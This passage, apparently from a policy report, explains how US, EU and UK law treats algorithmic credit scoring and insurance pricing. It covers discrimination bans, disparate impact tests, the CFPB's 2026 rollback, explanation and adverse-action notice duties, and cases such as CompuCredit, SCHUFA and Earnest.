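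Whether the ban worked depends on whether it was meant to stop insurers from judging people by their sex or to make men and women pay the same on average. A man and a woman who give identical answers on the form now get the same quote, but men and women still pay different amounts on average.

European lenders face similar bans. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal heard the case of a man whom the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused credit for an online purchase. The lender's scoring system gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000. The case was simple because the scorecard included the banned variables. If the company had used a few hundred spending features instead, he could not have cited an explicit penalty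 for his sex or language.

### American limits on credit-based insurance scores

California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit information to set premiums. Maryland bans it for home insurance and limits it for car insurance.

The effect of such a ban depends heavily on its wording. Michigan barred car insurers from using a "credit score" in a 2019 reform. Its definition covers the scores lenders use but excludes insurance scores, so insurers can still compute a score from the same credit file. The reform also barred pricing by postal code but allowed insurers to draw other territories.

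A ban on credit data can leave more people worse off than better off. Suppose an insurer charges 70 drivers with good scores $900 each and 30 drivers with poor scores $1,600 each, and their claims match those prices. Without the scores, and with nothing to replace them, it has to charge everyone $1,110. The drivers with poor scores each save $490, and the larger group with good scores each pay $210 more, which helps explain why Oregon's voters rejected a ban.

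The best evidence on who gains from banning credit information comes from Washington State, whose insurance commissioner temporarily banned its use in insurance pricing in 2021. Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Pricing Protection*, linked about 70 million American home insurance policies to mortgage records. Homeowners with low credit scores paid 24% more than those with high scores for the same cover. Washington's ban considerably weakened the link between scores and prices, as its supporters wanted. A state judge overturned the ban in 2022, ruling that the commissioner had exceeded his powers.

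A ban on using credit scores to price car insurance helps a rich person who forgets to pay bills as much as someone who has lost a job. It is also an imprecise way to narrow racial gaps. The FTC found that the scores raise the average predicted risk of African Americans, so a ban would probably lower what Black drivers pay on average, but many Black drivers have good scores and would pay more.

### What European lenders may not look at

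The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026, limits the data a lender can use to assess a borrower. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans. A lender must base its assessment on information about income, spending and other financial circumstances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. It may not use information from social networks or data in the GDPR's sensitive categories, such as health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership.

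The directive also protects people who have recovered from cancer. Each country must set a time limit, at most 15 years after treatment ends, after which insurers can't use the diagnosis when they sell cover linked to a loan.

The ban on social network data is fairly easy to obey, since a lender can choose not to collect it, but the ban on health data is much harder to apply to bank statements. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even when no prescription was necessary and even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. If Nadia lived in Germany, a court might well decide that her pharmacy payment was not health data, because her statement shows only the shop and the total. It would be harder to argue that a monthly payment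 to a dialysis clinic or a trade union doesn't reveal the customer's health or union membership.

A European lender with open banking access therefore receives data that it may not use. It could request totals for wages, rent and debt repayments instead of whole statements, or filter out sensitive payments before they reach the model. With a transaction foundation model, the lender has to filter first, because it can't remove union dues from an embedding afterwards. Even after filtering, a model could still infer a disability from patterns in the remaining payments. It is unclear whether a lender breaks the rule if its model relies on such a pattern without labelling it as health data.

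Another European proposal, the Financial Data Access regulation, would increase the supply of data by extending open banking to savings, investments, loans, some pensions, and car and home insurance. Under the regulation, which the Commission proposed in June 2023, customers could let another firm read almost all their financial data. Because of the risk of exclusion, the Commission left out data from life, health and sickness insurance, and data that lenders collect to assess a consumer's creditworthiness.

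The proposal would require the EU's banking and insurance authorities to write guidelines on how far firms may use data shared under it in consumer credit scores and in pricing life, health and sickness cover. These guidelines would be less strict than a ban, and the proposal wouldn't require any for car or home insurance. Parliament and the member states began negotiating the final text in 2025, and it is still a proposal.

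### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

American law has the most developed outcome test. The Supreme Court created it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and regulators later applied it to lending. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reproduces the official commentary on lending, which covered practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. A lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well.

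Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose account has been overdrawn in the past month, and this rule excludes 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants.

1. The people challenging the rule show that it causes the gap. Here it leaves 80% of white applicants eligible and 60% of Black applicants.
2. The lender shows that the rule serves a real business need. If people with a recent overdraft default three times as often as others, it probably passes.
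3. The challengers show that another rule would serve the need as well with a smaller gap. Suppose the lender could ignore overdrafts that the customer cleared within three days, and that this would exclude only 150 white and 220 Black applicants, with no more defaults per loan. The lender should then have used that rule.

Under the second rule, Nadia would pass this stage, because her wages cleared her overdraft after two days. Approval rates would still differ, at 85% and 78%, but the gap would be lawful unless someone found an even better rule. The test requires lenders to remove barriers that harm a group without enough benefit to the lender, not to equalize approval rates.

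The third step matters most for machine learning because a lender can nearly always show that its model predicts default. It also makes the search for less discriminatory models a legal question as well as a technical one.

European and British law have a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a firm whose neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A court would normally consider less harmful alternatives when deciding whether the practice is proportionate.

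### The American reversal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 now forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, sex, age and income from public assistance, though not disability. The act is implemented by Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote at the time. In 1977 the Federal Reserve stated in the regulation that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and that statement remained there for almost fifty years.

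The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. Under the commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming people because of a protected characteristic.

An analyst who lets software pick the most predictive features from bank data usually has no intention about race, so a proxy that emerges from training would be lawful under the CFPB's reading. The case is harder if a lender tests its model, finds the proxy and keeps it because it is profitable. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has distinguished between knowing that a policy will harm a group and adopting it for that reason. But the test results could help a plaintiff argue that the lender meant to discriminate,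 so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

#### The argument over the statute

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other grounds, and that this wording does not refer to effects. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the agency also objects that the old reading relied largely on legislative history. It further argues that the effects test may push lenders to weigh race in their decisions, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

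The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation, is challenging the rule in federal court in Washington, DC, along with the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies that test lenders' models, BLDS and SolasAI. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) replies that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", when it created the effects test in *Griggs*. This is one of its weaker points, because the phrase comes from the Court's opinion, not the employment statute it was interpreting. ECOA also has no phrase similar to that statute's "otherwise adversely affect" or the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable", which the Court partly relied on in 2015 when it voted five to four to allow disparate impact claims under that Act.

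The history supports the critics. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve adopted the effects test the following year. Bills from 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination failed. Failed bills are weak evidence of what a statute means, since Congress can reject a bill for many reasons. But Congress has also amended ECOA several times without changing the effects test, and in 2015 the Supreme Court treated similar inaction on housing law as a sign that Congress accepted such claims. The CFPB answered that, given the text, it was "not necessary to consider other factors", including the purpose of the Act.

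Critics also say the rule will increase discrimination. The rule's consequences can't settle what the statute means, but they bear on whether Congress should change it. In an early sign of those consequences, BLDS and SolasAI say in the complaint that they have already lost work as lenders demand less testing. Both firms have a financial interest in the case, but lenders could be expected to test less if the law no longer seems to reward it.

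Lawyers writing for Consumer Finance Monitor, which serves the lending industry, expect the trial and appeal courts to side with the critics if they rule on what ECOA means, and the Supreme Court to be much more sceptical. The courts might never rule on it, because NFHA also alleges that the CFPB analysed the costs badly, gave people too little time to comment and had no lawfully appointed director. If NFHA won on one of those grounds, the rule would go back to the agency and the meaning of ECOA would remain unsettled.

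Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October 2026.

#### Marketing and special programmes

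The same rule narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now covers only words and images, not decisions about where to open branches or advertise. The CFPB also holds that encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage another. NCLC expects lenders to use this freedom to show their best products to selected audiences online. People who never see an offer can't be refused it, so comparing approval rates wouldn't reveal the harm.

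For-profit lenders also lose a way to openly correct a gap between groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets them run special credit programmes for groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow, but they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau considers programmes that use these traits discriminatory towards the people they exclude. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that Congress expressly allowed them.

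### What remains in federal and state law

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision binds the agencies. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its own disparate impact rule. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that repeal would leave the Act's protection in place but could make it harder to enforce, since the courts would have to settle the details. The Act also covers disability, and courts have applied it to home insurance, though insurers have long fought this.

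No equivalent protects someone applying for a credit card, a car loan or a personal loan like Nadia's. Individuals can still sue under ECOA and ask a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But they will get little help from federal regulators. The FTC announced in August 2026 that it would never again pursue disparate impact claims, and agreed to relax some obligations it had imposed on car dealers in earlier cases.

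State law fills part of the gap. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful in New York. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending. Protection now depends heavily on where a borrower lives. A lender with customers in many states may still find it cheaper to test one model for every state than to maintain a separate one for New York.

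#### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts provides the clearest example of state enforcement against a lending model. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the "cohort default rate", the share of a college's former students who default on their loans, and she alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

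The college default rate illustrates the three steps. Using it can disadvantage graduates of colleges with many Black students, whatever their own records. The rate presumably predicts default to some extent, so Earnest could have claimed a business need. But people who want to refinance a student loan have usually been repaying it for a while and often have a job. A lender that can see their income and payments has less need to know whether their classmates defaulted.

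No court ruled on this argument, because Earnest settled. The company agreed to set up a system for governing its models, including fair lending tests, and to report to the state. The allegations relied partly on ECOA, so a plaintiff bringing a similar case today would have to rely mainly on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

### How American states test insurers

ECOA doesn't cover insurance, and traditional state laws on unfair discrimination mostly require premiums to match expected costs, a test that a proxy can easily pass. Colorado went further in a 2021 law on external consumer data, which includes credit scores, purchasing habits, education and social media. The law bars insurers from using such data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics.

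Colorado requires an insurer that uses external data to keep an inventory of its data sources and models, make senior managers responsible for them, document how it tests for unfair discrimination, and report to the state. These duties have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. They also cover data and models that an insurer buys from other companies.

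The governance rules don't prescribe a statistical test, but a draft that Colorado published for life insurers in September 2023 shows what one could look like. The insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then compare approval rates and premiums after allowing for factors such as age and smoking. If a group's approval rate was at least five percentage points lower, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, the insurer would have to investigate which external data was responsible.

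The legal definition of unfair discrimination is weaker than the word "testing" suggests. A disproportionately bad outcome for a group counts only if it exceeds the "reasonable correlation" between the data and the insurer's losses and costs. In the example of the two shops, group 1 paid $168 on average and cost the insurer $200. On a natural reading, the insurer could argue that the group did better than its costs justified, even though the shop was purely a proxy for the group. A stricter regulator might answer that the choice of shop has no reasonable connection with claims once the group is known.

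New York's approach is closer to the lending test. In a July 2024 letter, the state's regulator told insurers to check whether external data or an AI system disproportionately affects a protected class. If it does, they should look for a legitimate and fair explanation, then search for a less discriminatory alternative.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners can't make law, so it writes model laws and bulletins for states to adopt. Its December 2023 bulletin says that insurers should have a written programme for governing AI and remain responsible for data and models they buy. The bulletin encourages testing for bias but sets no threshold. About half the states had adopted it by 2025. The association has since worked on a standard set of questions for examining insurers' AI systems, with a pilot in twelve states planned for 2026. It has also worked on ways to supervise the companies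 that sell data and models to insurers. This work mainly helps regulators find out what insurers are doing, and gives them no new power to forbid it.

### The European AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 combines a few outright bans with duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include car and home insurance.

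The omission of car insurance is hard to justify on grounds of importance, because drivers have to buy it by law and a high premium can put a job out of reach. Insurers could reply that being refused life or health cover usually does more damage, and that equality and insurance law already applies to car and home insurance. But many of the disputes about proxies in this field concern car insurance, and the Act leaves them to those older laws.

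Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for possible biases and take steps to prevent them, keep records, and allow for human oversight. Before using the system, a lender or insurer must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The Act also includes duties to explain decisions. It doesn't set a maximum gap in approval rates or prices, or prescribe a measure of fairness. It is less of an outcome test than the American three steps, because a firm could follow the procedure carefully and still use a model with a large gap, as long as equality law allowed it.

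These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the start date are exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. Traditional scorecards may be exempt altogether, because Commission guidelines suggest that some uses of logistic regression fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

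One of the Act's outright bans, which has applied since February 2025, covers "social scoring" that leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, give the example of an insurer that obtains a person's spending records from a bank and uses an AI system to refuse life insurance or raise the premium, even though the records have no bearing on eligibility. This is very close to the case of the pharmacy payment that reaches an underwriter. The ban isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it could also cover a car insurer that did the same. The insurer's best defence would be that spending predicts claims and is therefore relevant. A court would then have to decide whether a correlation is enough to make two contexts related.

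## What must people be told about how their price was set?

Even where the law lets a firm use spending records, the customers concerned may want to know about it. In June 2008 the FTC sued CompuCredit, an Atlanta company that marketed Visa cards to people with poor credit. One card came with a limit of "up to $3,250" and an invitation to use it "whenever and wherever you want". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the company ran a behavioural scoring model that cut people's limits if they took cash advances, which it had advertised as a benefit, or paid any of these types of business:

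- direct marketing merchants
- marriage counsellors
- personal counsellors
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- bars and nightclubs
- pool and billiard halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

The FTC also alleged that CompuCredit cut some limits to less than people already owed, then charged them for being over the limit. A cardholder who owed $1,500 when her limit fell to $1,200 would have faced a fee without buying anything else. In early 2005 the company added "behavior scoring" to its fine print as one of several possible reasons for changing a limit. The FTC thought customers were unlikely to notice or understand this, and the fine print did not indicate which purchases mattered.

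CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC (2008) expected customers to receive more than $114 million in account credits and $3.7 million in cash. Most of this money probably had little to do with the scoring. The FDIC, a banking regulator that brought a parallel case, said the largest claims concerned a different card, which had a $300 limit and up to $185 in upfront fees. The terms the FTC announced dealt with misleading marketing and didn't ban behavioural scoring, so the company could presumably keep penalising people for seeing a marriage counsellor if it disclosed the practice clearly enough.

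### Four kinds of disclosure

A firm could tell a customer that it collected their data, that it personalised their price, which criteria it generally uses, or why they got their particular result. The table shows what Nadia could do with each piece of information.

| What the lender discloses | What Nadia would learn | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| It collected data | The lender has her June payments | Refuse access, or go elsewhere |
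| It personalised the price | Other people get different rates | Compare offers |
| Its general criteria | Overdrafts and high rent raise the rate | Object to a criterion, or change her habits |
| The reasons for her result | Her overdraft on 13 June raised her predicted risk most | Correct a mistake, challenge the decision, or prepare for the next one |

The first two mainly help her choose, so she needs them before she signs. The reasons for her own result can come only afterwards, and they matter most for correcting mistakes. Suppose the two $85 payments on her statement were gym fees, collected by a company that also makes loans, and the software classified them as debt repayments. Without the 0.37 the model added to her score for them, her predicted risk would fall from 9% to about 6.4% and her rate from 16.4% to about 14.9%. A general list of criteria wouldn't help her find this mistake.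 She would read that instalment loans count against applicants and assume this didn't apply to her because she had none.

People may also want to contest a criterion that the firm has applied correctly. A CompuCredit customer could argue that marriage counselling is none of a card company's business, even if it predicts default. Disclosing general criteria works well for this because journalists, campaigners and legislators can read them too.

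Knowing the criteria does not always help people become better risks. If CompuCredit had published its list of criteria, customers could have protected their credit limits by paying the marriage counsellor in cash or by not going. Neither would have made them more likely to repay, and not going might have made a divorce more likely. Publishing such criteria would only teach people how to look like better risks, which is a common reason firms keep them secret.

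The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy". They need to know a decision-maker's rules beforehand so that they can plan, and they need to know afterwards how those rules were applied so that they can hold the decision-maker to account. On this argument, a firm can't disclose one in place of the other.

### When an American lender says no

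The oldest American duty is to give people the reasons for their individual result. Under ECOA, a lender that refuses a completed application generally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. The lender must either give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

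If Nadia's lender refused her, an honest notice might list a recent overdraft, repayments to an instalment lender and high rent relative to wages. She could see that the lender had mistaken her gym fees for loan repayments. But the lender wouldn't have to tell her how much each reason counted or why it counted. The commentary even lets the lender write "length of residence" instead of telling an applicant she hasn't lived at her address long enough.

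A lender must also give its reasons to an existing customer if it makes that customer's terms worse without doing the same to everyone in the same class of account. This duty seems to cover many of CompuCredit's cuts, although the FTC based its case on deception and did not accuse the company of failing to give reasons.

Some lenders have given customers true but useless reasons for their decisions. In 2008 American Express cut the credit limit of an Atlanta businessman, Kevin Johnson, from $10,800 to $3,800. The company wrote to him that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped had a poor repayment history. It didn't name the shops, so he couldn't check the claim, avoid the shops or argue that shopping there was a poor predictor of whether he would repay.

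### When it says yes at a higher rate

Nadia's actual problem is that her loan is at 16.4% instead of 13.4%, and ECOA gives her much less help with that. If a lender responds to an application with a different offer and the applicant accepts it, the law doesn't count this as adverse action, so Nadia loses the right to be told the lender's reasons if she takes the loan.

Congress partly filled this gap in 2003 with the risk-based pricing notice. A lender must send one if it relies on a credit report and offers terms materially worse than the best terms that a substantial proportion of its customers get. To identify these customers, a lender may find the credit score that about 40% of its borrowers exceed and send the notice to everyone below it. In the notice, the lender tells the borrower that the credit report affected the terms and that a free copy is available, and gives the score and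 up to four key factors behind it. Lenders can instead give every applicant their credit score and some information about how it compares with other people's.

These rules fit poorly with open banking. Nadia's extra three points came from her bank transactions, so a notice about her credit score would list factors that had nothing to do with the increase. If her score was above the cut-off, she might not get a notice at all.

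A refused borrower's other rights depend on where the lender got the data, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental history. If a record comes from a consumer reporting agency, the legal term for credit bureaus and similar companies, she can get a copy and dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). If it comes from another third party, she may only be able to ask in writing what kind of information the lender used. She could therefore have a full right to correct the record of an overdraft, or almost none, depending on who supplied it. This is hard to justify, since a mistake harms her just as much either way.

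### When is a first insurance quote adverse?

ECOA applies only to credit, but the FCRA also covers insurance. It requires insurers to send an adverse action notice when they refuse cover or increase a charge because of a credit report. The wording left open whether the price of a first policy can count as an "increase", since the customer has never paid that insurer before.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court decided a pair of cases against Safeco and GEICO, which had sent no notices to customers who paid more than the best available rate partly because of their credit. The Court held that a first quote can count as a price increase, but only if it is higher than what the customer would have paid if the insurer had not considered their credit.

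Suppose an insurer charges a driver with excellent credit $900, and would charge $1,100 if it ignored credit. It must notify a driver whose credit file brings her price to $1,150, but not one whose file brings it to $1,050, even though better credit would have saved her $150. Under this rule, GEICO had no duty to notify its customer Ajene Edo, because he would have received the same quote with a neutral score. Safeco misread the law by treating first quotes as exempt, but the Court found its reading reasonable enough to avoid liability for a wilful violation. After the first policy, the new premium is compared with the previous one.

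The Court worried that if everyone below the best rate received a notice, nearly everyone would, and "formalities tend to be ignored". Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, replied that insurers can choose their own neutral score. Insurers are likely to base it on people with no credit history, who tend to be poor risks, so the neutral price may be high and few customers will pay more than that. The rule is also bad for correcting errors, because the $1,050 driver gets no notice even if a mistake in her file kept her from getting the best rate.

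Many states have adopted a model law on insurance scores that requires insurers to describe up to four main reasons for an adverse action, and a phrase like "poor credit history" isn't enough. But these duties apply only when an insurer uses credit information, so one that raised a premium because of shopping data it had collected itself could fall outside them.

### Can "purchasing history" be a reason?

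The CFPB's Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender must give specific reasons for its decision even if it uses a "black-box" model it doesn't understand well enough to explain. The CFPB publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick the closest reason if it wasn't the real one. If a model rejects someone because of their profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful.

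The circular also dealt with spending, citing CompuCredit. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy, the CFPB thought "purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" would probably not be enough of an explanation. The lender would probably have to specify the type of business, its location or the type of goods. On this reading, CompuCredit would have had to tell customers that it cut their limits because they paid a marriage counsellor. The CFPB added that disclosing a criterion truthfully doesn't make it lawful, since the criterion could still be discriminatory.

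The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 opinion on existing accounts. They were among 67 documents withdrawn, by NCLC's (2025) count. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said that it would keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". It didn't argue that these particular documents were wrong. The CFPB page for the 2023 circular now contains only a note that the content has been archived.

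The underlying law has changed much less. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons that accurately describe what the lender considered, and the definition of adverse action still includes changes to an individual account. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes in this year's rule, and none concerns these notices. A lender therefore still can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. It could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, but it might well lose. In 1983 a federal appeals court held in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* that a car lender's reason, insufficient credit references, was at best too vague. NCLC advises lawyers on how to use the withdrawn documents in court, where their reasoning may still persuade a judge.

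Enforcement is more doubtful. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fails to address fair lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

### One sentence in New York, and more in Colorado

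New York requires the second kind of disclosure, that a price was personalised. Since 10 November 2025, most companies that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A federal district court upheld the law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* puts the penalty at up to $1,000 per occurrence, after a warning letter and a chance to comply.

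The Act exempts anyone subject to the state's insurance law, and financial institutions to the extent that they are subject to the main federal law on financial privacy (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*). A New Yorker could therefore buy car insurance without seeing the warning that a shoe shop might have to show.

The exemption is defensible. Every car insurance quote depends on personal data, so the sentence would appear on all of them and help nobody choose. But the Act could have required more informative wording. A loyal customer like Ruth would benefit from knowing that her insurer had raised her price because it expected her to stay. She couldn't learn this from the New York sentence, which would be equally true of a quote based entirely on accident risk.

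Colorado will require companies to tell people more after an automated decision. The state's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). According to the law firm ZwillGen, a company will have 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. On request, it must also name the system and its developer, and give the types and sources of personal data used. People can then correct inaccurate data and have someone reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

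*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. That would let Nadia find the misfiled gym fees, no matter who supplied the records. The state has also adopted rules for applying the law, and *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they cover decisions about existing loans and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

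### A score can be a decision

In Europe the main right comes from the GDPR, whose Article 22 restricts decisions that firms make solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Firms may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. Even then, the person can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

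A refusal of credit clearly qualifies as significant, but a higher price may not. European data protection authorities have suggested that a personalised price qualifies if it is so high that it effectively excludes someone, so it is unclear whether Nadia's extra three points would qualify.

Credit agencies long argued that these rules did not apply to them, because they only supply a score and the lender decides. The Court of Justice dismissed that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A rejected loan applicant had asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA provided the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the items it used and their weights as a trade secret.

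The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain a score it hadn't produced and couldn't explain, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

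Much depends on how strongly a lender must draw on a score for Article 22 to cover the score itself. A bank that rejects everyone below a fixed score plainly draws on it strongly, but a lender that feeds the score into its own model alongside a hundred features from open banking could say that it doesn't. The score might then fall outside Article 22, although the lender's own automated decision would not. An applicant who wanted a full explanation would need to hear from both the lender and the company that produced the score, and neither could easily explain the other's part.

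### The ten-euro phone contract

The most important European ruling on what an explanation must contain arose from a dispute over a mobile contract of ten euros a month. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the assessment had reached this result, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had neither told her enough nor adequately explained why it couldn't.

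On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company that assesses someone's credit automatically has to explain the method it really used, clearly enough for them to see what part their own data played in the result (C-203/22). Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

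Nadia's lender could easily follow that suggestion by telling her that her predicted risk was 9% and would have been about 6% if she had not paid an overdraft fee. That would help her more than a formula with several hundred weights, and it would give her more information than an American notice, which could simply list the overdraft.

Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets as a reason not to disclose. That argument has some merit, since a competitor could copy a published model and applicants could try to game it. The Court held that a company can't decide for itself that secrecy takes priority, and that national law can't give it priority automatically. The company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

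This is a fair way to settle a real conflict, but it is slow and expensive for what is usually at stake. Few people would spend years in court over ten euros a month, so the ruling will help most people only if companies follow it without being sued.

### Newer rights in Europe and Britain

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers rights that are easier to invoke. Lenders must tell people when an offer has been personalised through automated processing of their data. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, that person can ask a human to explain the assessment clearly, including its logic and its effect on the decision. They can also put their own case and request a review. If the lender refuses them credit, it must tell them about these rights. The rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee approves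 the model's output.

Customers buying other financial products online are told less. Since June 2026, EU law has required companies that sell financial services at a distance to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise the price. Unlike New York's law, this rule covers insurance, but it doesn't require the seller to give reasons for the price.

The AI Act adds a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers adverse decisions that have significant effects and rely on a high-risk system, unless other EU law already provides it. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. Car and home insurance customers won't benefit, because the high-risk list doesn't include those types of insurance.

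In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, a firm could argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. People could still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The proposal would also let firms refuse requests for personal data that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this to refuse someone who wants an explanation in order to dispute a price.

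Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds if they don't rely on sensitive data such as health records. Firms must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome.

### Do people use the information?

There is little evidence that notices about terms and data work when people see them before they commit. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. In an OECD laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021, telling online shoppers about personalised prices had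 little effect on what they bought.

A concrete number at the right moment works better. *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (Adams, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports FCA trials with more than 300,000 insurance customers. When insurers printed last year's premium next to the new one, 11% to 18% more people switched or negotiated after a sharp price rise. Simpler wording and leaflets had little effect. The FCA made the comparison compulsory in 2017 but evidently didn't find it enough, since it later banned price walking.

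Being able to correct errors also seems worthwhile. The FTC reported in 2012 on 1,001 Americans who checked their credit reports with help from researchers. About one in five found an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. For about 5% of all participants, the correction raised their score enough that they might have got a cheaper loan. Someone who gets a standard letter, though, has to find and dispute the error without that help.

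The evidence that credit information helps borrowers improve is modest but encouraging. In an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, 2021) found that those who received emails telling them they could look up their credit score were slightly less likely to fall behind on payments. Because the emails didn't explain why a lender had refused someone, the study is only indirect evidence about adverse action notices.

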